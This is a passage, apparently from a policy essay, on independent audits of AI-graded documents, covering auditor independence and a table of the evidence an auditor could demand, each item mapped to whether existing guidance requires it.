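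A company may decline to renew rights it grants an auditor voluntarily, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face a similar pressure because their clients pay them. A contract signed before the work begins that fixes the length of access and the right to publish would reduce this pressure.

### Evidence an auditor could demand

None of the AI guidance is binding on document auditors. In the table, "yes" means a published document calls for the item in a comparable use of graders, and "partly" means the document covers only part of the item or makes it optional.

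| Evidence | Does existing guidance ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Comparison with human labels on a representative sample | Yes: the Network |
| The grader's version, prompt and settings | Yes: the Network, Chehbouni and colleagues |
| Logs of what the grader received and answered | Yes: the Network |
| Separate documents for tuning and for measuring errors | Partly: the Network, in advice about the tested model |
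| Sensitivity and specificity for each criterion and document type, with counts | Partly: Chehbouni and colleagues ask for results that are not averaged together |
| Experts' agreement with each other, and whether they worked blind | Partly: Komarla and Szymanski provide fields for both |
| Minimum accuracy, set before the results arrive | Partly: Komarla and Szymanski leave the level to the team |
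| A test of how many relevant passages the search software finds | No, though financial auditors must consider whether a company's information is complete |
| Fresh validation after a change of model, rubric or document type | No firm rule: Chehbouni and colleagues ask only for a maintenance plan |
| Records that show whether the document's claims are true | Not in the guidance on graders, but financial audit standards require evidence of this kind |
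| The right to publish the grader's error rates without the company's approval | Not in the guidance on graders, though Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's reports |
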